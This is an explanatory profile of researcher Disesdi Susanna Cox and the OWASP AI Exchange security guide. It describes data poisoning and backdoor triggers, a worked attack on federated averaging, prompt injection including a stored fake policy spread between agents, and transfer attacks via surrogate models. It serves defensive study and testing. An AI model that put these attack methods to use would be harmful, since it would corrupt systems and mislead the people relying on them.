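# Disesdi Susanna Cox and the OWASP AI Exchange

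## How the OWASP AI Exchange began and how it is organized

Disesdi Susanna Cox, who now also publishes as Disesdi Shoshana Cox, is an AI security researcher and a core author of the OWASP AI Exchange, a free guide to attacks on AI systems and the defenses against them. OWASP's list of contributors credits her with "Federated learning, testing, and much more". The guide's entries have no bylines and anyone may copy them without naming a source, so it takes some work to establish what she contributed.

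### Origins

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit foundation whose volunteers publish free guidance and tools for software security. Rob van der Veer founded the AI Exchange there. He is Chief AI Officer at Software Improvement Group, a Dutch software consultancy, and was lead author of ISO/IEC 5338, an international standard on the life cycle of AI systems. According to OWASP's *0. AI Security Overview*, the project started in October 2022 as the "AI security and privacy guide" and took its present name a year later to stress worldwide collaboration.

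OWASP described everything in an early version under the new name as draft. It took contributions through a Word document as well as GitHub (a site where people store and jointly edit files), and appealed for urgent help because the people writing security standards for the EU's AI Act needed input by mid-December. OWASP said the Exchange would "drive standards" rather than set one, and its *AI Exchange Charter* says the same. The project goes further in its current overview, where it describes the Exchange as "effectively and informally" the standard in AI security.

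In March 2025 OWASP made the Exchange a flagship project, citing its critical importance. At the same time, it gave flagship status to the GenAI Security Project, which publishes the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications.

The OWASP AI Exchange covers attacks on AI systems. It leaves out harm that people do with AI, such as using a chatbot to write malware. It also leaves out attacks that any software might suffer, because other manuals already deal with those, so an organization has to add the Exchange to an existing security program. The guide uses the term "AI" broadly, to include large language models, linear regressions, sets of hand-written rules and lookup tables built from statistics.

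### The eight sections

Most of the guide consists of entries on threats and controls. A threat is a way an attacker could harm a system, its data or its users. A control is a measure that prevents a threat, detects it or limits its damage. Each entry has a permanent link, and controls have short names in capitals, such as RATE LIMIT. The entries are in eight sections, numbered 0 to 7, each of which is one long web page.

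Section 0 is the overview, with an introduction to the field and the navigation aids described below.

OWASP's *1. General controls* section covers controls that apply regardless of the threat. It starts with governance. An organization should know where it uses AI and who is responsible for each use. Next come controls that limit the data an organization keeps, since attackers can't steal records it never kept. The remaining general controls are based on the assumption that a model will sometimes misbehave, because of an attack or an error, and are meant to limit the effects. For example, a car's software can keep the trunk shut while the car is moving, even if the driver seems to have asked for it to open.

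Section 2 covers input threats, in which the attacker only has to use the running system. An evasion attack alters a model's input to make its output wrong, as when a spammer chooses words that get past a filter. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions; the attacker can type it directly or hide it in a document that the system will later read. The section also covers extracting training data, copying a model by collecting its answers, and running up the owner's costs. Many of these attacks depend on repeated trial and error, so limiting the number of requests helps against several of them. OWASP's *2. Input threats* gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 interactions. At one per minute, the attack takes about 167 hours, or a week, and someone may notice it in that time.

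Section 3 is about threats during development. The best known is data poisoning, which means tampering with training data so that the model misbehaves. AI development needs more protection than ordinary software development because data scientists have to train on real data, while programmers can usually test with invented data.

Section 4 covers conventional attacks on the live system that have consequences specific to AI, such as stealing a model's parameters from a server or changing the reference documents that a chatbot consults. These attacks can closely resemble those in section 2. In an example from OWASP's *4. Runtime conventional security threats*, an attacker sends a customer-support system a message containing an invented return policy. One AI agent saves a summary to a shared store, and other agents repeat the policy to customers. The attacker didn't break into anything, but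 the lasting damage is in the stored data, and the guide classifies the threat there.

The last three sections focus less on threats. Section 5 explains how to test AI systems by simulating attacks. Section 6 covers the duties that privacy law adds to security, such as consent and limits on the purposes for which an organization may use personal data. Section 7 contains references and training material.

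Sections 2 to 4 therefore sort threats by how the attacker gets in rather than by the damage. OWASP explained this choice in the early draft using the example of model theft. An attacker can copy the parameters from a live server, take them from a data scientist's files, or reconstruct the model by querying it. The loss is much the same each time, but the defenses have little in common, and the guide is meant to connect each threat to its defenses.

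### From a system to its threats and controls

That arrangement is awkward for a reader worried about a particular outcome, since the relevant threats may be spread over three long pages. The AI security matrix instead sorts the same threats by outcome first and point of attack second. Its first column lists the asset and the kind of harm, the next the point of attack, and the last the threat. Someone who wants to be sure that a model behaves as intended finds seven threats together: direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, evasion, tampering with the deployed model, tampering with the model during development, data poisoning, and a supplied model that was already corrupt on delivery.

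OWASP's "periodic table of AI security" has the same order and adds the controls for each threat, with links to their entries. General governance controls apply to every row.

Most systems face only some of the possible threats, so a complete list can mislead. The risk analysis in section 0 narrows the list through threat modeling, which means describing a system in a structured way to find what could go wrong and decide what to do about it. The reader answers questions about who trains the model, who runs it, whether the system inserts retrieved documents into the model's input, and whether the model can trigger actions. Each answer adds certain threats or rules them out.

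If a threat applies in theory, the next step is to check whether it could cause harm. For example, an AI agent that reads untrusted web pages is exposed to indirect prompt injection. But if the owner is worried only about leaking company data, and the agent has no means of sending data out, OWASP treats the risk as theoretical and lets the owner leave it unaddressed. Likewise, there is no point in guarding against the reconstruction of training data that was never sensitive. An unnamed author, writing in the first person, reports having seen many organizations defend themselves against threats that did not matter to them.

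For the risks that remain, the reader estimates likelihood and impact, then decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. The reader then settles which supplier is responsible for what, checks that suppliers do their part, selects controls, accepts whatever risk is left, and repeats the process as the system changes.

### A worked example: data poisoning

An imaginary payments company trains its own model to recognize fraudulent transfers. Which threats are relevant depends on who trains or fine-tunes the model. Because the company trains it, the relevant threats are data poisoning and direct tampering with the model in the development environment. If the company had bought a finished model, the relevant threat would have been supply-chain poisoning, and the company would have needed to check the supplier.

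The company next considers whether anyone has a motive to attack. OWASP's example of a weak motive is a patient who sends in a photograph for a skin diagnosis and gains nothing from a wrong answer. Fraudsters, however, gain a great deal when a fraud detector misses them. Where attackers have this much to gain from poisoning, OWASP advises a high level of protection for the training data.

The entry is number 3.1.1 in OWASP's *3. Development-time threats*. It describes how an attacker can alter data in storage, in transit or at a supplier, or feed false records into a live system whose data is later used for training. Insiders can use most of these methods too. The entry distinguishes sabotage, which worsens the model's answers to ordinary inputs, from targeted poisoning, also called a backdoor, which affects only inputs that contain a trigger. One of its examples, a model that has learned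 to let through any transaction of one particular amount, fits the payments company.

Testing tends to reveal sabotage, but it usually misses a backdoor because testers try normal cases. Nobody can find the backdoor by reading the model's parameters the way they would read program code, either.

The entry refers to controls at three levels. The first is the general controls from section 1, especially those that limit the effects of misbehavior. The second is controls that protect the development environment: restricting access to training data, keeping it in separate areas, hiding it from engineers even while it is in use, and checking where outside data came from. The third is measures against the poison itself. OWASP also tells readers to look under the parent category, which here adds the model ensemble.

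| Control | What the company would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality control | Check records against stored hashes (digital fingerprints) and flag records that deviate from the rest | Careful attackers make poisoned records look normal |
| More training data | Add clean records to outnumber the poisoned ones | Works only if the poisoned records are few |
| Training data distortion | Add noise so that the model does not learn the trigger | Fails if the attacker can reach the data after the distortion |
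| Adversarial training | Train on slightly altered examples | Suits triggers that are themselves slight alterations |
| Poison-robust model | Prune the trained model or retrain it on clean data | Retraining needs data the company knows to be clean |
| Model ensemble | Train several models on random parts of the data and ignore one that disagrees | Loses force as the share of poisoned data grows |

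The advice is to weigh cost against effect, begin with the highest risks, and make cheap improvements early. For the payments company, that points to access restrictions, logging and hashes before anything more ambitious. A separate, well-guarded training environment should come next, because distorting the training data achieves little if an intruder can add poisoned records afterwards.

Statistical checks need more care because, as OWASP warns, strict filtering can discard rare but genuine records. In fraud detection, rare records are often the valuable ones. OWASP suggests two thresholds, one that removes extreme records and a lower one that only alerts a person. Finally, the company could send every transfer above a fixed sum to a human reviewer, whatever the model's output. This would cap the loss on any single transfer, though it would not remove a backdoor.

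The entry and its controls include very few measurements, so the company has to weigh the controls largely by its own judgment and experiments. OWASP does give figures for selective amnesia, a form of retraining that makes a model forget both its task and any backdoor, then teaches it the task again. OWASP says this can work with clean data amounting to 0.1% of the original training set and runs about 30 times faster than training from scratch. The speed figure comes from MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, so it is a poor basis for a payments company's plans.

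The same entry mentions federated learning, one of the subjects credited to Cox, as a technique that reduces data pooling but creates more places for poisoning attacks.

### Editing, reuse and size

Every page has an "Edit page" link to the project's GitHub repository, where anyone can propose a change. People can also raise an issue, send a suggestion to the leadership or apply to become an author. OWASP screens applicants before admitting them to a closed discussion channel. Van der Veer remains lead editor. OWASP asks contributors not to promote commercial tools, to disclose any connection with work they cite, and to label significant AI assistance, stating what the AI did and how much of it.

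The project updates the text continuously instead of issuing yearly editions, although readers can download a snapshot. Even section titles change. The section on input threats was still called "threats through use" in December 2025. The whole guide is marked CC0, which means the authors give up their copyright. A company or a standards body can therefore use any passage without attribution, though OWASP asks for credit where possible.

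The guide and its group of authors have grown quickly. In December 2025, OWASP's *0. AI Security Overview* listed over 200 pages and over 70 authors. By November 2026, the home page, OWASP's *AI Exchange*, listed 383 pages, and the overview listed over 170 people in the authors group.

The public list of contributors is much shorter, with 83 people from 25 countries. The larger figure counts members of the authors group, and membership doesn't show that someone wrote anything. Not everyone on the public list wrote guidance either. A dozen entries mention only a review of the EU AI Act security standard in summer 2026, and another is for designing the contributors' page. People missing from the list can edit it on GitHub, so a credit is not necessarily an independent assessment of someone's work. Some credits are specific enough to match to a passage, such as Andrew Stokes's for adding selective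 amnesia. Cox's credit names two subjects but doesn't specify the rest of her contributions.

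## Cox's path into the project and her work on federated learning

In April 2022, six months before van der Veer started the guide, Cox published a paper on how to defend machine-learning systems. In an interview for GlobalDots' *AI Red Teaming Isn't Enough*, she said that she started as a red teamer, attacking systems with their owners' permission, and that in about 2010 she began looking into how AI systems break. OWASP wrote in a speaker biography for a 2024 conference that she had also worked on AI for aerospace and defense. Her GitHub profile, disesdi, lists her as Chief Data Officer of BobiHealth.

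### The 2022 paper

Cox's *Securing AIML Systems in the Age of Information Warfare* (2022) proposed an architecture for MLSecOps, which adds security measures to each stage of MLOps. MLOps is the routine by which a company collects data, trains a model, puts it into use, monitors it and retrains it. Much of this cycle can run automatically, so a false record may influence a live model without anyone having looked at it. Cox's architecture includes systems for auditing, for finding threats in the data and for detecting information warfare, which generally means deliberate attempts to mislead an opponent through the information it receives.

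Three years later, *Threat Modeling AI* (Cox, 2025) listed continuous monitoring, registries of models and data, and gated approval among the typical parts of such a pipeline. They are most useful together. If monitoring picks up strange output, engineers can use the registry to find which data went into the model. Gated approval then keeps a retrained model out of service until it has passed its checks.

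The paper's threat modeling has two parts. One is a game-theoretic model of information warfare, which Cox built on the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). The US Air Force officer John Boyd used this cycle to describe how opponents react to each other. A machine-learning system fits the cycle fairly well, since it takes in data, interprets it, produces an output and often triggers an action. An attacker who can corrupt the incoming data doesn't need to break into the later steps.

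The other part is what Cox calls boolean-path threat modeling. Such methods generally describe an attack as a chain of true-or-false conditions that must all be true. For data poisoning, the chain might be that the attacker can write to the training data, that no check removes the false record, and that the retrained model goes live. Defenders can close that path by making any one condition false, although another path may stay open. Cox combined the paths with measures of resilience, meaning how well a system withstands an attack and recovers from it. True-or-false conditions are easy to audit, but on their own they are a poor fit for a filter that catches most poisoned records and misses a few.

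### Was it the first MLSecOps paper?

In a 2026 biography of Cox, the security training organization SANS calls this the first MLSecOps paper and says it "remains the state-of-the-art for AI defensive architectures". Cox made a similar claim to GlobalDots about being first, and said the paper also had the first architecture for putting this kind of defense into practice. People usually supply their own biographies, so SANS's description is probably not independent of hers.

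The term MLSecOps itself is older. Eugene Neelou, co-founder of the AI security company Adversa AI, wrote that he coined it in 2017. Neelou (2022), in *Introducing MLSecOps*, also presented his own pipeline, which has six stages from planning to monitoring and three security measures for each. A colleague of his repeated the 2017 date in a post for Robust Intelligence (2023). That date is for the term, though, not for a paper, and Neelou's slides cite no MLSecOps paper from before April 2022.

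The subject is older too. Cox's reading list, the *MLSecOps Reference Repository* (disesdi, 2023), includes a 2010 article called "The security of machine learning" and a January 2022 survey by Huaming Chen and M. Ali Babar of threats and practices in software that uses machine learning. So Cox was not the first to write about securing these systems, though she may have been the first to publish a paper that set out an architecture under the name MLSecOps. This narrower claim is plausible, but neither she nor SANS offers a comparison with earlier work that would settle it.

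The "state-of-the-art" claim is weaker. Cox's abstract mentions no experiment comparing her architecture with others, and the field has moved on since 2022. For example, OpenSSF, a foundation for securing open-source software, published a practical guide to the same problem in 2025, *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*. SANS doesn't explain why the older design should still be ahead. The paper did get some attention in the field, including an episode of The MLSecOps Podcast devoted to it, *A Closer Look at "Securing AIML Systems in the Age of Information Warfare"*.

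### Her roles in the project

On its contributors' page, OWASP credits Cox for federated learning and testing but gives her no title. The page lists van der Veer, Aruneesh Salhotra and Behnaz Karimi as the leadership team.

Cox's titles at the Exchange come from biographies and from Cox herself. OWASP's 2024 speaker biography describes her as a core member of the Exchange team who contributes to ISO standards and to requirements for the EU AI Act. In her July 2025 slides, Cox listed the EU AI Act requirements team, "Gap Analysis Research Lead" and "AIX Core Red Team Member" (AIX is the AI Exchange). Gap analysis usually means comparing what existing standards cover with what they should cover. Infosecurity Magazine and SANS both place her on the core author team. SANS also gives her the title of AI Policy Lead, which Cox used in the GlobalDots interview.

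None of this conflicts with the contributors' page, since someone can lead policy work without belonging to the leadership team. But the page does list such roles for other people, including Chris Cochran as leading the work on AI agents in 2026 and Chris Ancharski as a member of the leadership team for part of 2024. Contributors can edit their own entries, so Cox's may be out of date. So far, the only sources for her policy title are her own statements and her biographies.

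OWASP credits Cox for testing and federated learning. It also credits five other people with the testing section and a sixth with security testing and AI red teaming, so her share of that material is unclear. She is the only person on the page with a credit for federated learning, so it is reasonable to think she wrote much of the guide's entry on it, or at least shaped it.

The public credits don't connect her to any particular sentence, and other people may have rewritten the entry since. Her reading list adds little evidence. Its section on federation shares one reference with the guide's entry, a paper by Franziska Boenisch and colleagues on how a dishonest server can recover users' data, but anyone writing about the subject might well cite it.

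### The federated learning entry

The entry is in section 3, on threats during development, where OWASP classes federated learning as a control for AI engineers to apply. It is meant for training data spread over several organizations or devices. Training normally requires copying all the data to one place, where a single break-in could expose all of it. With federated learning, the raw data stays where it is.

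OWASP describes four steps:

1. A central server sends the current model to the participants, called clients.
2. Each client trains the model further on its own data.
3. The clients send their updated models back.
4. The server combines them into a new shared model.

OWASP sums up the trade-off as a lower risk of all the data leaking and a higher risk of some of it leaking. Federated learning may also let an international organization train on data it can't legally move across borders, and sending models can take less bandwidth than sending the data. The shared model may learn from a wider range of data.

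The added risks are mostly about who the participants have to trust, including the server. A model's parameters carry traces of the data used to train it, so a dishonest server can manipulate the model it sends out, compare it with the version a client returns, and work out some of that client's records. OWASP says that federated learning does not sufficiently protect clients from the server, and that they need further measures such as adding noise.

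Clients are a problem too, because any of them might send a poisoned update. There may be a great many, running on phones or sensors that are hard to secure. The model also travels back and forth between clients and server, which gives thieves more chances to copy it. Even if nobody cheats, people who query the finished model may be able to extract training data from it.

This is a useful warning for readers who assume that data is private if it never leaves the device. OWASP is less helpful on what to do about poisoning, because it says in its data poisoning entry that federated learning requires additional controls but doesn't specify which ones.

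### How one participant can distort the model

The size of the poisoning problem depends on how the server combines the updates in the fourth step. OWASP gives no formula. The usual method is federated averaging, which weights each party's parameters by its share of the data:

new value = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₖwₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

Here n is the number of records a party trained on, and w is the value it sends for one parameter. The server repeats the calculation for every parameter in the model.

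Suppose three hospitals have 100, 300 and 600 records and send the values 1, 2 and 3. The average, weighted by number of records, is (100 + 600 + 1,800) / 1,000, or 2.5. If an attacker controls the smallest hospital and sends 50 instead of 1, the average rises to (5,000 + 600 + 1,800) / 1,000, or 7.4, which is far above the 2 and 3 that the honest hospitals sent.

Having only a tenth of the data doesn't limit the damage the attacker can do, because it can send a larger number. If it wanted a result of 100, it could send 976. It could also claim to have more records than it does, if the server doesn't check.

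Robust averaging replaces the plain average with a rule that extreme values affect less. Researchers also call it Byzantine-resilient aggregation, "Byzantine" being their term for participants who may send anything at all. It is the subject of one part of a project described in Virginia Tech's *Objectives of Research*, which Ning Wang leads. These are the results of some simple rules in the hospital example:

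| Rule | All three honest | Smallest hospital sends 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| Weighted average, with values capped at 5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Median of the three values | 2 | 3 |
| Median weighted by number of records | 3 | 3 |

The weighted median doesn't move, but only because the largest hospital has 60% of the records and so decides the result. If the attacker controlled that hospital, the weighted median would be whatever the attacker sent. The cap works only if someone knows in advance what a normal value looks like. These rules also have a drawback when every hospital is honest. A hospital with unusual patients may have good reasons to send unusual values, and a median largely ignores them, even though more varied data was one of the reasons to use federated learning.

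Secure aggregation addresses the other problem, that the server could inspect what each party sends, by letting it learn only the total. *Privacy and Security Controls*, a guide from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, describes a method in which clients exchange public keys and use them to derive masks, which are numbers that hide their updates.

For example, the honest hospitals' weighted values are 100, 600 and 1,800. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. If the secrets are 700, 250 and 400, the hospitals might send 1,050, 300 and 1,150. None of these reveals much by itself, but the secrets cancel out in the sum, which is still 2,500. The server divides by 1,000 and gets 2.5 as before. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which the masked numbers look completely random.)

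GovTech warns that this doesn't stop malicious clients from submitting poisoned updates, or the finished model from leaking data. In the example, the attacker's 50 would go through the same process and the server would still get 7.4. The attack would also be harder to detect, because the server never sees the separate values. For the same reason, it can't cap a value or take a median, so the simplest versions of the two defenses conflict.

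One possible way around this is for clients to prove that they followed the rules. In another part of the Virginia Tech project, Wenjing Lou and her team are developing cryptographic methods for clients to prove that their data and training program are intact. It is hard to say which combination of defenses works best. *A Review of Federated Learning Attacks* (2025) covers secure aggregation, anomaly detection and differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise to hide individual records. It identifies the lack of standard evaluation metrics as a key gap.

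### The patent

Cox has also worked on the poisoning problem outside the Exchange. She told GlobalDots that she got a patent in 2024 for a "defensive federated architecture". It is US patent 12,093,400, listed in Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents All Time* as "Systems and methods for model security in distributed model training applications".

PatSnap's *Patent Drafting Analysis of BOBI, INC.’s Model Security in Distributed AI Training* lists David Esra and Susanna Cox as the inventors and BOBI, Inc., of San Antonio, apparently the same business as BobiHealth, as the owner. The application dates from February 27, 2024, and the patent office granted the patent on September 17 of that year. SANS writes that Cox "holds" a patent, but more accurately, she is a co-inventor of one that a company owns.

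The patent covers a system that trains a model on health data from many users' devices, with pregnancy monitoring as the main application. The readings can include pulse, blood pressure, contractions and counts of a baby's kicks. The device first compares new readings with set thresholds and filters out anomalies. The system then applies differential privacy to the remaining data, trains a local model on it, and checks that model for signs of tampering. After the device sends the model in, the central system checks it again before combining it with models from other users.

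Checking on the device catches bad data before it affects any model. But an attacker with full control of the device might be able to skip those checks, so the check on the server matters too. The server check appears to require looking at each user's model separately, which would make simple secure aggregation difficult to add.

PatSnap, which sells patent-analysis software, considers it a weakness that the patent doesn't claim any particular way of setting the thresholds. BOBI filed a second application under the same title in August 2024. The examiner rejected all 20 of its claims as obvious combinations of earlier inventions, according to Prosecution Insights' *Systems and Methods for Model Security in Distributed Model Training Applications*, last updated in April 2026. That rejection was not final and doesn't cancel the patent already granted, but it suggests that much of the general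 approach was already known.

### How Cox taught the guide

Cox presented the guide to practitioners in at least two talks, one at OWASP's 2024 conference in San Francisco and one for OWASP's Hamburg group in July 2025. Both were about threat modeling and relied on four standard questions: what a team is building, how it could fail or be attacked, how to respond, and whether the response was good enough.

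Cox's main point about AI was that data is now the route of attack. In *Threat Modeling in the Age of AI*, Cox (2024) wrote that data was the "new oil" in 2012 and is the "new attack vector" in 2024. An attacker typically looks for a mistake in the code of ordinary software, but data poisoning can work even if the code has none.

She therefore told audiences to start mapping the possible points of attack by learning about their data's flows (the routes it takes through the system), provenance (where it came from and what has happened to it since) and governance (who is responsible for it and what rules apply). She included data scientists' experiments, because they use and produce valuable data that a company may not be tracking.

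In the hospital example, the model updates belong on the map because they are sent to the server while the records stay at each hospital. The updates' provenance matters because the server can't inspect the records that produced them. Governance would include deciding who may reject an update or exclude a hospital. The team can then look up each point's threats in the Exchange and choose controls. Cox recommended the guide for this purpose in both talks.

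She also gave her audiences three questions of her own: "Is it secure?", "Can we operationalize?" and "Does it scale?" She used "operationalize" to mean making security routine, especially monitoring data and outputs. A team that checks its training data by hand once may have a secure model that week, but the check does little good if new data arrives hourly. Cox thinks a team probably already has security problems if it has no plan for monitoring, or if it's unclear how the plan would scale.

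In 2024 Cox treated these as the first questions to ask about a system. By 2025 she had moved them to the end, under the fourth standard question, as a way of "quantifying success". They work better as opening questions. Asking "Is it secure?" can lead a team to discuss dependencies it had overlooked, but the team can't quantify anything unless it also decides what to measure and what result would be good enough.

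## Testing AI systems and Cox's criticism of AI red teaming

Cox has been especially outspoken about testing, the other subject OWASP credits her for. The guide she helped write has a long section on how to do AI red teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses, but she thinks the form companies now sell gives little real protection.

### What the guide tells readers to test

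The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* page recommends three kinds of testing. Penetration testers look for conventional ways into the databases, network and development environment. Testers also run the model on inputs with known correct outputs, which can reveal that poisoning has changed its behavior. Finally, they attack the model through its input, for example with prompt injection. Most of the page covers these input attacks, which OWASP treats as one part of AI red teaming.

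The three kinds overlap. An attacker might break into a database in the ordinary way and plant text that later works as a prompt injection, so penetration testers and AI testers ideally work together.

The threats to test for depend on the system. For models that classify or predict, the main threats are evasion, model theft, and poisoning. For models that generate text or images, they are prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data, and output that harms the software receiving it. AI agents add others, such as unauthorized use of tools and attacks that spread from one agent to the next. These lists are a starting point, and readers should choose threats from the whole guide after threat modeling.

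To test for prompt injection, testers collect known attacks, drop any whose success the owner would accept, and adapt the rest to the system. A car dealership, for instance, may not want its chatbot to quote prices. Where possible, testers check the result of each attack automatically, for example by searching the response for digits after asking for someone's phone number. They send the attacks through the same filters that real users face, and repeat them because a model may answer differently each time. A system can still pass if an attack succeeds, because the owner may accept the risk if an alarm would bring someone in quickly enough to prevent serious harm.

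Some useful tests don't involve the model. Suppose a chatbot retrieves company documents, one of which only Group A may read. The tester runs the same query as a member of Group A and as an outsider. The member's search results must include the document, because otherwise the query may just be a poor match for it. If the outsider's results contain any part of the document, the system fails, even if the chatbot would have declined to use it.

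One example of an evasion test involves a private model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The testers consider theft of the model very unlikely, and trial and error on the live system produces nothing harmful. They then train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target, on a database of horse photographs. Several altered images that fool the surrogate also fool the target, and one of them would cause unacceptable harm. The system fails the test because an expert with a few days could do the same.

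For agents and document-retrieval systems, the OWASP AI Exchange also tells testers to set a minimum level of coverage before testing and to report anything they did not test as a finding.

### Tools and authors

The page covers ten open-source tools, five for predictive models and five for generative ones, including Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's Garak. It has ratings for popularity, community support, scalability and ease of integration, but not for how many weaknesses a tool finds. A tool with more than 3,000 stars on GitHub, for example, gets the top popularity rating. The ratings are also old. The OWASP AI Exchange dates the assessment to September 2024, although a few entries have figures from that December. The Exchange warns that such tools often rely on published attacks and won't necessarily protect against new ones.

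In an earlier PDF edition, this chapter contained little besides the list of threats and the tool reviews, so most of the detailed procedures were probably added later. OWASP credits Iryna Schwindt, Jolly Trivedi, Maryam Alhasmei, Rajiv Bahl and Yuvaraj Govindarjulu with the testing section, S M Zia Ur Rashid with AI red teaming and security testing, and Onurcan Genç and Vishnu Prashanth Sridhar with the tests for document retrieval. Behnaz Karimi leads the Exchange's work on AI red teaming, according to her speaker biography for an OWASP conference.

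Niklas Bunzel, a researcher at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany, is credited for adversarial machine learning, "mostly evasion". The surrogate test is close to both his and Cox's interests, but the credits don't show who wrote it.

### Why no test can cover every attack

In November 2025, Cox and Bunzel published *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, a paper on surrogate models. They wanted to help organizations estimate the risk from attackers who can't see inside a model. Such attackers can still build a surrogate, find inputs that fool it, and try those inputs on the real target. This often works because of transferability, the tendency of an attack built against one model to work on another.

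They explain transferability using adversarial subspaces, which are connected regions of altered inputs that fool a model. A subspace's dimension is the number of independent directions in which someone can alter an input and still fool the model. The more dimensions two models' subspaces have, the more likely those subspaces are to overlap, and an input in the overlap fools both models.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured these regions in networks that recognize handwritten digits. For one pair of simple networks, an average of about 44 independent directions fooled the first network, and about 25 of those also fooled the second. The figure of 25 dimensions, which Cox often has to defend, comes from this experiment. The averages vary a lot between models, and were about 15 and 2 for a pair of convolutional networks, the type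 long standard for images. The researchers also built a task on which attacks failed to transfer between two types of model, so transfer isn't inevitable.

Cox and Bunzel argue that full coverage would require finding every region where the target's subspace overlaps with that of any surrogate an attacker might build. There are too many possible surrogates, and the regions are too large to search. There are also too many possible inputs to test them all. Even if every pixel could only be black or white, a 28-by-28-pixel picture of a digit would have 2^784 possible versions, or about 10^236.

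They also cite a proof that one problem of fitting a simple classifier to data with outliers is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. This is only indirect evidence, because the problem is about training a model, not testing a finished one. The paper's conclusion casts doubt on "full or even adequate coverage". The argument supports the doubt about full coverage well, but mathematics can't determine whether coverage is adequate, because that depends on what the system does and how much risk its owner can accept.

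### Measuring how similar two models are

Since nobody can test every surrogate, Cox and Bunzel propose testing a few that differ from each other. They choose them by centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give the formula:

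CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

To calculate it, a tester feeds the same n inputs to both networks and records how strongly the neurons in one layer of each network respond. K is a table of how similar the first network's responses are for each pair of inputs, and L is the equivalent table for the second network. H subtracts the averages, and tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal of the resulting table. HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, is large when the two tables have the same pattern. Dividing by the square root removes differences of scale.

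For example, take two layers with one neuron each. Three images produce responses of 0, 0 and 3 in the first layer and 0, 3 and 3 in the second. Subtracting each layer's average gives −1, −1, 2 and −2, 1, 1. Multiplying these pairwise and adding the products gives 2 − 1 + 2 = 3, which the formula squares to get 9. The same calculation for each layer with itself gives 6² = 36. The (n − 1)² terms cancel, so CKA is 9 / √(36 × 36), or 0.25. The score is low because the first layer responds identically to images one and two, while the second responds identically to images two and three. If the second layer's responses had been 0, 0 and 30, the score would have been 1.

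### Choosing the surrogates

Cox and Bunzel suggest counting a surrogate as similar to the target if its score is at least about 0.55, and as dissimilar if it is at most about 0.35. A team should use at least three surrogates, with at least one from each group, and preferably five or more. With five candidates, the selection might look like this:

| Candidate | CKA with the target | Decision |
|---|---|---|
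| A | 0.60 | Use as similar |
| B | 0.56 | Use as similar |
| C | 0.45 | Leave out |
| D | 0.34 | Use as dissimilar |
| E | 0.30 | Use as dissimilar |

The team then builds attacks against A, B, D and E and tries them on its own model before release. Attacks from A and B should transfer most often. But A and B probably share many weaknesses, so a third similar model might add little. D and E may expose different weaknesses. If attacks built on E also work, the team has reason to worry, because an attacker could succeed without coming close to copying the model.

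*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) is the source of the thresholds. It compared 20 image classifiers and found scores from 0.32 to 0.57, with an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Candidates A and E would fall outside that range. The thresholds are two standard deviations from the average, so if the scores follow a bell curve, about 95% of pairs fall between them and are left out. A team that downloads five standard networks might easily be unable to use any of them.

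The formula compares two layers, and the score for a whole network apparently averages over all pairs of layers, including early layers paired with late ones. That would explain why 0.55 counts as similar on a scale that goes up to 1. Klause and Bunzel also tried a version that only compares layers at similar depths. Its scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.75, and Cox and Bunzel suggest thresholds of 0.7 and 0.45 for it.

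### How strong is the evidence?

Cox and Bunzel report no experiment of their own. They don't show that a mixed set of surrogates finds more weaknesses than the same number chosen at random, which is the most important comparison for their proposal. They say regression, a way of predicting one number from others, will turn the test results into an estimate of risk, but they give no equation, data or example.

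They cite the earlier study as evidence that CKA can predict how often attacks succeed, but its results were mixed. Klause and Bunzel found no consistent correlation between network similarity and attack transfer, and the most similar pair, at 0.57, had one of the lowest transfer rates for some attacks. Large, complex networks were generally easier to fool with transferred attacks than small ones, so size may matter more than similarity.

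Their best result came from a decision tree, a model that makes predictions through a series of yes-or-no splits. The tree predicted the success rate of targeted black-box attacks, which aim at a particular wrong answer without using the attacked model's internal details. Of those predictions, 96% were within one percentage point of the true rate. For all targeted attacks, black-box or not, the figure was 8%, and the tree did slightly worse than always guessing the average. The tree's inputs included the number of layers in each network, which might have let it recognize networks it had seen in training. If so, the 96% is weak evidence of how well it would predict for a new model.

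The CKA score itself can be unreliable. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) analyzes a popular method of estimating it. With too few inputs and neurons, the estimate can be close to zero even when two networks represent everything identically. A team that samples too little could mistake a near-copy of its model for a dissimilar one.

The paper also shifts from evasion in its abstract to poisoning at the start of its case against full coverage. Cox (2025), in *250 Seconds To Breach*, wrote that the same mathematics makes evasion, prompt injection and poisoning possible, which may be why she treats them together. But evasion and poisoning need different tests. A team can test for evasion by trying altered inputs on a finished model. To test for poisoning, it would have to tamper with training data and retrain the model, and the paper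 doesn't explain how surrogates would help with that.

### Does the method work for language models?

In *AI Red Teaming Has A Subspace Solution*, Cox (2026) restated the method in five steps and wrote that it can map the adversarial subspaces of "any AI system, anywhere". This goes well beyond her paper with Bunzel, which called such mapping "likely infeasible" and offered similarity as a substitute. Testing four or five surrogates can be useful, but it samples a very large space rather than mapping it.

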